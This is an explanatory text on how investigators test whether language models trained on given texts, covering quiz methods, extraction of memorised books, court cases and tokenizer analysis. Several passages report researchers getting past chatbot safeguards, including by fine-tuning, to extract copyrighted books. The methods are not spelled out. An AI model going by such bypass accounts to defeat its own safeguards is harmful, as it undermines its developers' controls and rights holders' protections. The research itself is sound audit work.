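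The order test and the marker tests need log-probabilities. Two other well-known methods work from ordinary replies.

*Speak, Memory* (2023), by Chang and colleagues, uses a fill-in-the-blank task called name cloze. The investigator takes a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contains only one proper name, masks the name, and asks the model to supply it. Knowledge of English alone isn't enough to fill in a passage such as "[blank] wound the clock by hand and went down to supper", so a model that gets the name right must have information about that book.

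A model can learn characters' names from reviews, study guides and quotations without training on the book itself, as with Harry Potter. *OWL* (2025) used the same task and found high scores for famous titles such as *Alice in Wonderland* and accuracy near zero for less prominent works. Name cloze is therefore least informative for lesser-known authors, who most need a test. A model may have trained on an obscure novel and still fail every question about it.

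Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, use a multiple-choice quiz:

1. Take a passage from the book and have a language model paraphrase it three times.
2. Ask the suspect model which of the four versions is the exact text. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.
3. Repeat the question with the options in all 24 possible orders, because models tend to prefer certain letters.
4. Average the share of correct answers over the book's passages, and compare it with the share for books published after the model's training ended.

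The last step is essential because a model can score above 25% on a book it never trained on. Rastogi and colleagues found that a simple word-counting program could tell human text from machine paraphrases in most of the benchmarks they tried. A score is therefore evidence of training only if it exceeds the model's score on new books.

On 165 books, DE-COP averaged 72% accuracy for models that return only text. ChatGPT picked out the real passages from *The Hobbit* nearly 80% of the time, while human volunteers did poorly on both old and new books. But Duarte and colleagues only suspected that the older books, mostly bestsellers, were in the training data, and the unseen books all dated from 2023 or later. The method also seems to need many passages per book. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025), DE-COP scored only 58–63%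 on single passages with GPT-3.5.

### The O'Reilly books study

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), the best-known use of DE-COP, tests whether OpenAI trained on the paywalled parts of books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. Co-author Tim O'Reilly is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

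The researchers cut 34 books into 13,962 passages of roughly 110 words. The publisher gives away the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four, and the researchers counted everything else as non-public. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases. For each OpenAI model, they averaged each book's quiz scores, then calculated an AUC for how well these averages separated books published before the model's training cutoff from those published after it. They left out books from the cutoff year.

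| Model | Training cutoff | AUC, non-public text (95% interval) | AUC, public text | Correct answers on books after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 | 78% |

The GPT-4o test compared 19 older books with 5 newer ones. An AUC of 0.82 means the older book had the higher score in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs. When the researchers shuffled the labels "before" and "after" at random, they got an AUC this high only 1.4% of the time. The gap is therefore unlikely to result from chance in which books fell into which group. But the test cannot show that training caused the gap, because publication dates were not assigned at random.

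Rosenblat and colleagues argue that the dates themselves don't explain the result, because all four options in a question are about the same subject, so new names and events should not give the real passage away. They also note that GPT-4o mini, which has the same cutoff, scored close to chance on the same quiz. But a smaller model might miss a difference in style that a larger one detects, which weakens this control. When another model, Qwen 3.5, wrote the paraphrases for a sample of the passages, the gap between the two models narrowed to 0.81 against 0.68.

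The researchers also moved the dividing date. If language drift alone explained the result, any date should separate the books about equally well. The passage-level AUC was 0.635 at the real cutoff and 0.53 to 0.58 at earlier dates. The higher value is consistent with training, but its 95% interval, 0.504 to 0.750, includes the values for the earlier dates.

Some dates after the real cutoff scored even higher, which led the researchers to check their "unseen" books. Two of the five had been partly available before the cutoff, because O'Reilly sells draft chapters in advance. Dropping one of them, *Building Green Software*, raised GPT-4o's AUC for all text from 0.79 to 0.86. The researchers say the original figure is too low if the model trained on those drafts. The early sales also leave only three books that the model certainly could not have trained on.

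A model's general ability could also affect the results. The last column of the table shows that newer models are much better at spotting human writing in books they cannot have trained on. The AUC partly corrects for this because it compares books within one model, and a model equally good at spotting human writing in every book would score 0.5. But GPT-4o may be better at this on subjects that its training data covers well, and older books have had more time to attract quotations, tutorials and forum discussions. The researchers concede that some of the familiarity could come from quotations online or from text that users pasted into ChatGPT.

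For the same reasons, the study is weak evidence that OpenAI came to rely more on non-public books between the two generations of models. The AUC intervals for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o overlap, the older model's result is based on only seven books from before its cutoff, and the models differ in size and design. The paywall itself also doesn't seem to matter. Across whole books, GPT-4o's AUC was higher for non-public text, but when the researchers compared the last free passage of each chapter with the first paid one, the free passages scored slightly higher (0.80 against 0.74, a difference that could be due to chance).

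Together, the results make it more likely than not that GPT-4o trained on text from at least some of these books. They do not show how OpenAI got the text. All the books were also in the pirate library LibGen.

### Who has to plan ahead

O'Reilly Media could get much firmer evidence about future books by hiding a different random string in the paid part of each one, but it is too late to do this for books already on sale.

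| Method | What the owner must do before publication | What the tester needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | Keep unpublished text of the same kind | Log-probabilities |
| Order test | Put the items in random order | Log-probabilities |
| Traps and random strings | Plant a string drawn by lot and keep the unused ones | Log-probabilities |
| STAMP | Publish one of several rewordings, chosen at random | Log-probabilities |
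| Name cloze, DE-COP | Nothing | Text replies |

The methods with a known false positive rate therefore mostly require both advance planning and access that the leading companies withhold, while the methods open to everyone lack a valid comparison. DE-COP may also be becoming less effective as models improve. Rosenblat and colleagues calculate that once a model picks the real passage in more than 96% of questions about unseen books, single passages may no longer reveal any difference between seen and unseen books. GPT-4o was already at 78%, and the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable.

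Recent work aims to close this gap with planted text. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) uses only a model's replies to test whether a developer fine-tuned it on a watermarked dataset, but does not cover pre-training. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hidden markers with a false positive rate low enough for use in court, and reports 36,000 trials across different model sizes and attempts to remove the markers. It relies on earlier membership research for how detectable its five kinds of marker are, so the trials are only indirect evidence of what a 2026 chatbot would retain.

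A marker can occasionally work without log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could give every article a random nine-digit number. A chatbot with search switched off could then be given the end of an article to see whether it supplies the right number. The chance of guessing it is one in a billion for each attempt.

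## Getting the model to reproduce its training text

A long enough passage of ordinary prose can serve the same purpose as a planted number. A model might produce "four minutes slow" by chance, but not a whole paragraph of the Marnby history page. In an extraction test, the investigator therefore treats a long enough match as evidence that the model was trained on that text. The test doesn't require planted text or log-probabilities.

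### The standard test

The usual test takes a passage of 100 tokens:

1. Give the model the first 50 tokens and nothing else.
2. Let it write 50 more, always choosing the token it considers most probable.
3. Compare the result with the real continuation. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 tokens match.

Fifty tokens are about 38 words. The test works well on a base model, which has gone through pre-training but not the post-training that produces a chatbot. A base model only continues text. A chatbot given half a paragraph about Marnby's clock is more likely to comment on it or ask what the user wants.

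*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes two obstacles to getting a chatbot to reproduce its training text. Chat software puts the prompt in the user's turn and makes the model start a new turn, so the model never directly continues the prompt. Post-training also teaches the model to avoid some requests. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue a sentence about the number of staff at the BBC, it replied that they hadn't given it complete information. They later showed that it had memorised the passage.

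Measurements can greatly understate how much a chat model has memorised because of the way it answers. In the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model, only 0.02% of tokens belonged to a 50-token run that also appeared in public text collections. The figure was at least 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model that continues text. After the researchers got past the chat model's safeguards, it produced training text about 150 times as often.

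### Counting repeated tries

A single try can also miss text that the model would produce on another attempt. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different replies. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The model's first choice was correct for the first 36 tokens, but the true 37th token was only its second choice. The standard test, which always takes the model's first choice, therefore departed from the original text there and never returned to it. When the model instead chose at random among its 40 most likely tokens, it had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly.

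If p is the chance of success on one try, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the Pythia passage, p is 0.162:

| Tries | Chance of at least one exact reproduction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 58.7% |
| 10 | 82.9% |
| 14 | 91.6% |
| 27 | 99.2% |

Under the standard test, this passage would count as not extractable, although a user who asked repeatedly would need only about six tries on average to get it. The formula assumes independent tries, so if an investigator turns the randomness off, a hundred tries may be no better than one.

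An investigator who can see log-probabilities doesn't have to generate any text to find p, the chance that one try produces the 50-token passage, because p is the product of the 50 token probabilities. An investigator who sees only text has to prompt the model repeatedly and count the successes, which takes many tries when p is small. If p is 0.1%, it takes 2,302 tries to have a 90% chance of seeing the passage at least once.

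Even 0.1% is a very high probability for 50 exact tokens. If a model assigns each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of all 50 is about 0.5%. At 50% per token, it falls to about one in a quadrillion. Ordinary prose has many places where several different words would fit, so a model rarely assigns a long passage a high probability unless it has memorised it.

### Whole books in downloadable models

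Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used these probabilities to measure how much of a particular book a model has memorised. They tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 base models with downloadable weights. They divided each book into overlapping 100-token passages, each starting ten characters after the previous one, which gives about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated the share of the book covered by 50-token continuations whose probability exceeded a chosen threshold.

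The results for two books show how much this share can vary. Both books are in Books3, which all three models in the table were trained on. One of them, *Sandman Slim*, is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit against Meta.

| Model | Book | Share with p of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | First Harry Potter book | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
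| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | First Harry Potter book | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | First Harry Potter book | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B with only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, and it wrote out nearly the entire book. But the model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. A company can therefore truthfully report that its model rarely reproduces training text, even if the model can reproduce a few books almost in full.

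To check that they were measuring memorisation, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to their minimum threshold, a 0.1% chance of being generated. In one of these novels, the most probable of roughly 62,000 passages had a chance of about one in 10 quadrillion. The threshold is therefore very cautious, and the study probably undercounts what the models memorised.

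### Books from commercial chatbots

Ahmed and colleagues did something similar with chatbots, for which they had no log-probabilities. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue exactly. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying more of the text.

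An exact-match test is too strict for output of this length, since one changed word in a novel would count as a failure. The researchers therefore measured near-verbatim recall:

1. Find blocks of consecutive words that appear in both the output and the book, in the same order.
2. Merge blocks if no more than two words separate them in either text, then discard any block shorter than 20 words.
3. Merge the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, and keep only those with at least 100 matching words.
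4. Add up the matching words in these blocks, leaving out the gaps, and divide by the length of the book.

Both merging steps also require the gaps in the two texts to be similar in length. Suppose a 1,000-word guide to Marnby shares blocks of 60, 45 and 30 words with a chatbot's output. One changed word separates the first two blocks, which merge into a block of 105 words. The last block is 40 words further on, so it stays separate and the final step discards it. Near-verbatim recall is 105 / 1,000, or 10.5%. The method discards some real extraction to avoid counting stock phrases.

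Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the first Harry Potter book when simply asked to. Gemini produced 76.8% of the book for $2.44, with a longest block of 9,070 words, and Grok produced 70.3% for $8.16, with a longest block of 6,337 words. The other two chatbots' safeguards had to be bypassed first, after which Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%.

Most of the experiments extracted 10% or less of the book, although the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words. The percentages can't be used to rank the four models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that extracted the most.

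The measure also leaves out text that copies a book's content but not its wording. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output included the book's characters and retold the opening scene. As with name cloze, the model could have learned these details from summaries and fan sites.

Companies have since replaced all four models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was gone from Claude's chat page by the end of November 2025. The results show what those versions had memorised, but not what models on sale in late 2026 would produce, since both the training data and the safeguards may have changed.

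*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a newer study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also used older models. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 in a way that got past their safeguards. They report that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, with single verbatim passages of more than 460 words.

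The long passages are strong evidence of memorisation, but the coverage percentages are not. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that coverage counts matches of only five words, collected from 100 outputs per excerpt. The prompts also summarised each excerpt, so a model could sometimes rebuild a short phrase from words in the summary. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the reported coverage was 20–51%, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 consecutive words.

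For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the models on artificial stories instead of real books, and they described the extraction as near zero. But GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. A better check would have applied the whole procedure to books published after the models' training ended. Cooper helped write the studies whose stricter standard he defends, but others can check the numbers and methods behind these objections. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also reports that the three models reproduced the same parts of the same books. Shared training data could explain that, but so could the prompts, since all three models received the same summaries.

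### From a long match to membership

Extracting memorised text from a model is evidence that the text was in its training data, because a model can only memorise text it was trained on. It is hard to decide how long a match must be before it is unlikely to be a coincidence. In the earlier infini-gram measurements, people often wrote six-token sequences that already existed elsewhere, so a match of that length is very weak evidence.

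To set a minimum length for overlap, Nasr and colleagues compared older text with news articles written after the public corpus RedPajama was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. They doubled this to be safe, and 50 tokens became the usual minimum. They also excluded output with little variety, such as lists of numbers or repeated spaces.

"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" checked whether 50-token passages from closed models were real text or made up by searching for them in a 9-terabyte proxy corpus with a suffix array. The corpus combined four public collections, the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma. With $200 worth of queries, the study found more than 10,000 different passages from ChatGPT that matched the corpus word for word. This count is a minimum, because the model may also have reproduced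 training text that the proxy corpus lacks.

The 50-token rule is a sensible safeguard, but the evidence for it is narrow. The researchers measured overlap in news reports, which vary more in wording than contracts, software licences or recipes do, and they excluded quotations. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) attempts a more formal account of when a reproduction is valid evidence, partly to help courts assess expert witnesses.

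An investigator also has to make sure the text didn't come from the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot to repeat the first sentence of a novel and includes the sentence in the request, the reply shows only that the chatbot can follow instructions. Summaries and leading questions can also supply the words, though less obviously. Web search has to be off too, because the chatbot could copy the text from a web page.

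The sentence about Marnby's clock is 13 words long, too far below the minimum to count even if the model reproduces it every time. The history society would do better to give the model the opening of its page and check whether the next 40 or 50 words match. A match would be good evidence that the model trained on that wording, unless the words are a list of dates or a stock notice.

### Near-duplicates and the identity of the source

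Even a convincing match does not show that the model trained on the particular page where the investigator found the text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by removing text from the training data and starting again:

1. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
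2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 documents.
3. They deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the data.
4. They trained new models from scratch on what remained and repeated the test.

The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers took a small random sample of these, searched the original data, and found a near-duplicate of each. The near-duplicates, which had different punctuation or one changed word, had survived the deletion, and the models had learned the passages from them.

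The researchers then deleted more text, removing every stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. The new model still completed about 1% of the sequences, but many of these were now patterns that a model could work out for itself, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had independently composed the same original prose.

The researchers used small models and had them generate only 25 new tokens, half the usual minimum, so the experiment doesn't show that 40% of ordinary extraction results are wrong. In most of the cases it uncovered, the model had memorised a text slightly different from the one the researchers had removed.

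In another experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deliberately got models to reproduce texts they had not been trained on intact. They took recent texts that were almost certainly absent from the models' earlier training data, including a social media post of about 1,000 characters, and fine-tuned models on many damaged versions of each. In the versions of the post, about half the tokens were random and no long stretch of the original survived, yet even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced the post word for word. A developer is unlikely to do this by accident, but training on excerpts and error-filled transcriptions could have a similar, weaker effect.

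Quotations create a similar problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 model did not train on whole copyrighted books, according to Cooper and colleagues, but it still gave high probabilities to four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They included passages from the King James Bible and a quotation from Barack Obama's 2004 Democratic convention speech, both widely available online. Someone who tested only those passages might have accused Microsoft of training on Coates's book.

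A long extraction is therefore evidence that the training data contained this wording, or something very close to it. If other copies of the text exist, as they did for *The Herd*, more evidence is needed to show that a particular copy was the source.

A feature found in only one copy of a text can help narrow down the source. If the model reproduces the history society's misspelling of the clockmaker's name within a long matching passage, the society's page or a copy of it becomes the most likely source. The length of a match can also help, because scattered quotations might explain 50 tokens of a novel but are unlikely to explain 9,000 consecutive words. A model that reproduces that much probably trained on at least a complete chapter, though the length doesn't identify the file.

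### When the model does not reproduce the text

As the LiRA experiments suggested, failure to extract a text is weak evidence that it was absent from the training data. A model learns something from every document it trains on but stores few of them word for word. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, trained on Books3, which contains *Sandman Slim*, but had memorised less than 0.4% of the novel by the measure described above.

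The model may also have memorized the text but not produce it in response to the investigator's prompts. Nasr and colleagues examined passages that GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, could complete when given their opening words. When they instead prompted the model with random snippets from Wikipedia, only 35% of those passages appeared in hundreds of billions of tokens of output.

Safeguards in commercial chatbots add another difficulty. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, distinguish memorisation, which happens in training, from a model's outputs, which depend on the design of the whole system. A company can reduce verbatim copying in its chatbot's replies without removing the memorised text from the weights.

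Ahmed and colleagues encountered several kinds of refusal. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, but a more intensive attempt extracted further text from the books they tested, so the model could reproduce more text than it first did. Grok 3 reproduced Orwell's *1984* until the researchers' 24th request to continue, then declined and offered to continue the story in its own way. Gemini's interface sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to a page about its protection against reciting copyrighted material.

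Investigators should record how an attempt failed. A refusal or an empty reply gives almost no information about the training data, because a model can recognise a famous title or a request for copyrighted text without having memorised the book. If the model continues the passage but gets it wrong on many attempts, it probably hasn't memorised the passage well enough to reproduce it from that prompt, though it may still have been trained on it.

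One result from the commercial study shows that a chatbot's failure to reproduce a book is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on that book. All four chatbots failed at the first step with *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel they almost certainly hadn't seen because it was published in July 2025, after their training data ended. They also all failed with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance they may well have trained on, since it is in Books3 and the companies could easily have obtained it.

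### GEMA v. OpenAI

The Munich Regional Court has used reproduced text as evidence of what a model contains. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. On 11 November 2025, the court ruled largely in GEMA's favour, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Ahmed and colleagues cite the case as an example of extraction with simple prompts.

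According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's output and decided that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. OpenAI argued that users produce the chatbot's output and are responsible for it. RTÉ reported that the court disagreed and held that GEMA was entitled to compensation for the copies in both the models and the output.

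Researchers also infer memorisation from a long match. Near-duplicates matter less for GEMA's claim than for tracing a sentence to its source, because the claim concerned the words of the songs. GEMA didn't have to show which lyrics website or songbook had supplied them.

OpenAI appealed the ruling in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and in May 2026 the case was still pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The case could go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a Hungarian case already before that court, C-250/25, may settle some of the same questions of interpretation.

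The Munich Regional Court applied similar reasoning to music when it ruled against the music generator Suno in another case brought by GEMA, on 31 July 2026 according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court considered six compositions and held that the model contained copies because the originals could be extracted from it. The court also found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube, which the reproduced music alone could not have shown. In Getty's case against Stability AI, which makes image generators, a British court had reached a different conclusion about whether a model contains copies.

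Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in several copyright cases, though he had no clients in the field when they wrote the article. Their test concerns legal liability, and an investigator who only wants to know about the training data can accept text that is much harder to extract. A 50-token passage that appears once in a thousand tries is still good evidence of training, because a model is normally many orders of magnitude less likely to produce a given passage of ordinary prose that it hasn't seen.

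## Comparing models that differ in date, maker or training data

Errors and habits usually involve too little text for an extraction test. If a chatbot misspells the name of Marnby's clockmaker the way the history society does, only one word matches. An investigator can instead check which models make the mistake. If models trained on the society's page misspell the name and otherwise similar models don't, the page becomes a candidate source.

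Two commercial models almost never differ only in whether they trained on a particular source, and any other difference between them might explain the misspelling.

| Comparison | What it holds constant | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained before and after the source appeared | The earlier models certainly lack the source | Size, ability and all other recent data |
| Successive versions from one maker | Some of the data, filters and training methods | Size, other new data, post-training |
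| Models from different makers | Date and rough ability, if the investigator picks rivals released together | Data mix and post-training |
| A closed model and a fully open one | Little, but anyone can search the open model's data | Nearly everything |

The comparison with a fully open model is most useful for ruling out a source. If OLMo makes the same mistake and its training data contains no copy of the page, a model can evidently produce the misspelling without training on that page.

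### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist spotted it in a journal article in 2022, and by early 2025 it had appeared in nearly two dozen. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, suggested that the phrase came from software reading straight across the two columns of a 1959 article, where "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right.

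Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace a nonsense phrase found in scientific papers to scans of two 1950s papers. They gave language models snippets of the 1950s papers to see whether the models would continue with the phrase or with something sensible. GPT-3, from 2020, consistently produced the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one GPT-3.5 model, the phrase was about 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely continuation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it.

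The researchers then compared what they knew about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely route. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* reports that they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper.

| Step | Shown or inferred |
|---|---|
| Scanning joined words from separate columns | Shown, in excerpts from the scans |
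| Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English | Shown |
| Those papers contained a translation error | Inferred, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot |
| GPT-3 completes the phrase, and GPT-2 and BERT do not | Shown |
| GPT-3 learned it from the scanned papers | Inferred |
| The phrase reached GPT-3 through Common Crawl | Inferred from lists of datasets, without a search of the archive |
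| Chatbots then spread it to more papers | Inferred from its rise in the 2020s |

Common Crawl is a reasonable guess, since it was GPT-3's largest source, but the comparison doesn't rule out Books1 and Books2. GPT-3 was also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, so the phrase might have been in GPT-2's training data but not memorized. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes on the same data, so testing a version about the size of GPT-2 would have helped separate the effect of size from that of data.

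It is also unclear where GPT-3 learned the phrase, because the Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 also predate the model. The prompts came from the 1950s papers, which suggests that it learned the phrase from the scans, but a model that had learned it elsewhere might produce it after any passage about bacterial cells. Prompts from other old papers on the same subject would have tested that possibility.

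The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 add little evidence about where the phrase came from. By the time those models appeared, the phrase was in more papers and in a 2023 story in the Spanish newspaper El País. Newer models can learn it from articles about the mistake.

### When a model's knowledge stops

To compare models from before and after a date, an investigator needs to know how recent their training data is. Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, but a model may have learned one source from a much older copy. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimate a separate "effective cutoff" for each source:

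1. Collect the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages, with a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and average the rest.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1:

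relative perplexity(month) = (average for month − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

The month with a score of 0 is the effective cutoff. This comparison uses the same pages every month, so it largely avoids the differences in subject that made WikiMIA unreliable.

| Models | Wikipedia text in the training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | Full copy from March 2020, repeated three times | March 2020 |
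| RedPajama | Full copy from March 2023, plus older pages in Common Crawl | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | Nothing from wikipedia.org, but copies on other sites | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's effective cutoff is almost four years older than its newest copy of Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Common Crawl snapshots contain many old pages, and deduplication misses copies with small differences, such as extra spaces or changed citation numbers.

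Marnby's council could use the method to find out roughly which year's version of its website a model had learned, if it had kept dated copies of a few hundred pages. The method would not work for the history society's single page, because the results became inconsistent with only 50 documents. It also needs log-probabilities. Cheng and colleagues left closed models out of their main results because they could not check the answers.

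Asking a chatbot about facts that change each year is simpler but less reliable. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models on 18 recurring facts, with three wordings of each question. The answers did not point clearly to one year.

### What a tokenizer reveals about the data mix

A new version of a model may show a trait because its maker changed the mix of training data, for example by adding more code or languages. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can help outsiders detect such a change. Some companies publish the tokenizer of a closed model so that customers can estimate their bills.

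Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with single bytes, which in English are mostly single characters, and finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text. That pair becomes a new token, and the process repeats. For example, "t" and "h" might merge into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". The order of the merges depends on the sample.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, work backwards from this order. Suppose a sample contains only English and computer code, and α is the share of English. These are invented counts, in thousands per megabyte:

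| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 5 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 20 |
| a + n | 15 | 2 |

If the developer's program merged "th" first, that pair must have been at least as common in the sample as a semicolon followed by a line break:

30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 20(1 − α), so α ≥ 0.33

If it merged the semicolon and line break next, ahead of "an", then:

20(1 − α) ≥ 15α + 2(1 − α), so α ≤ 0.55

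Two merges already put the share of English between 33% and 55%, and thousands of merges narrow the range much further. In general, for every merge and every competing pair p:

Σ αᵢ × c(i, merged pair) ≥ Σ αᵢ × c(i, p)

The sum runs over the kinds of text i, αᵢ is the share of each kind, and c is how often a pair occurs in that kind after all the earlier merges. Hayase and colleagues have to count pairs in their own samples of each kind of text, so some of the inequalities conflict. They use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that violate the inequalities by the smallest total amount.

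In tests on tokenizers built from known mixtures of ten languages, the method's typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. For five kinds of English text, which share most of their vocabulary, it was about 1.3 points. The estimates also got worse when the samples were unlike the developer's. Using Wikipedia samples for tokenizers built on ordinary web pages raised the error for ten languages to about 1.7 points.

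| Tokenizer | Estimated contents of its sample |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English, including 15% books |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code, 3% languages other than English |
| GPT-4o | 39% languages other than English, 7% books |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 17% books |

The percentages describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of Llama's training data, but the estimate from Llama's tokenizer is 23.1%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mix of text. Companies also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer has 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's and 27,744 added ones, so most of its merge list reflects OpenAI's choices.

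A tokenizer can suggest what changed between versions of a model, but it cannot show whether a developer used a particular book or website. If a habit first appeared in GPT-4o, for example, one possible cause would be the large increase in languages other than English. Developers can easily withhold this evidence. Anthropic did not publish Claude 3's tokenizer, and *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that developers can run a model without the ordered list of merges, which reveals much more than the vocabulary alone.

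### The names chatbots give to invented experts

Comparing models from different makers can help explain a pattern that no phrase search would find. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to invent scientists and other experts. They used one set of 30 prompts to request a single person and another to request a pair, then counted how often each name appeared.

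| Maker | Most typical name, at its highest rate | Regular partner, at the pair's highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Elena Vasquez, 67% | Marcus Chen, 23% |
| Google | Aris Thorne, 93% | Lena Petrova, 37% |
| OpenAI | Elara Voss, 23% | None |

The three companies probably train on much of the same web text, so if that text alone determined the names, their models should favour the same ones. The differences suggest that something specific to each company matters, such as its post-training or training data the others don't use. There is less evidence for Google, because Brzozowski and Chung tested only one Gemini model.

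The names also change between versions. Elena Vasquez appeared in 67% of single-person replies from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in 6% from the later Sonnet 4.6. With 30 prompts for each model, those figures represent 20 replies and 2 replies, with 95% intervals of roughly 49–81% and 2–21%. This fall is unlikely to be due to chance, though smaller changes, such as the rise from 16% for Opus 4.1 to 30% for Opus 4.5, could be.

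Brzozowski and Chung say that Anthropic actively suppressed the name. Their counts are consistent with that claim, but new training data could have made the name less common without anyone intending it.

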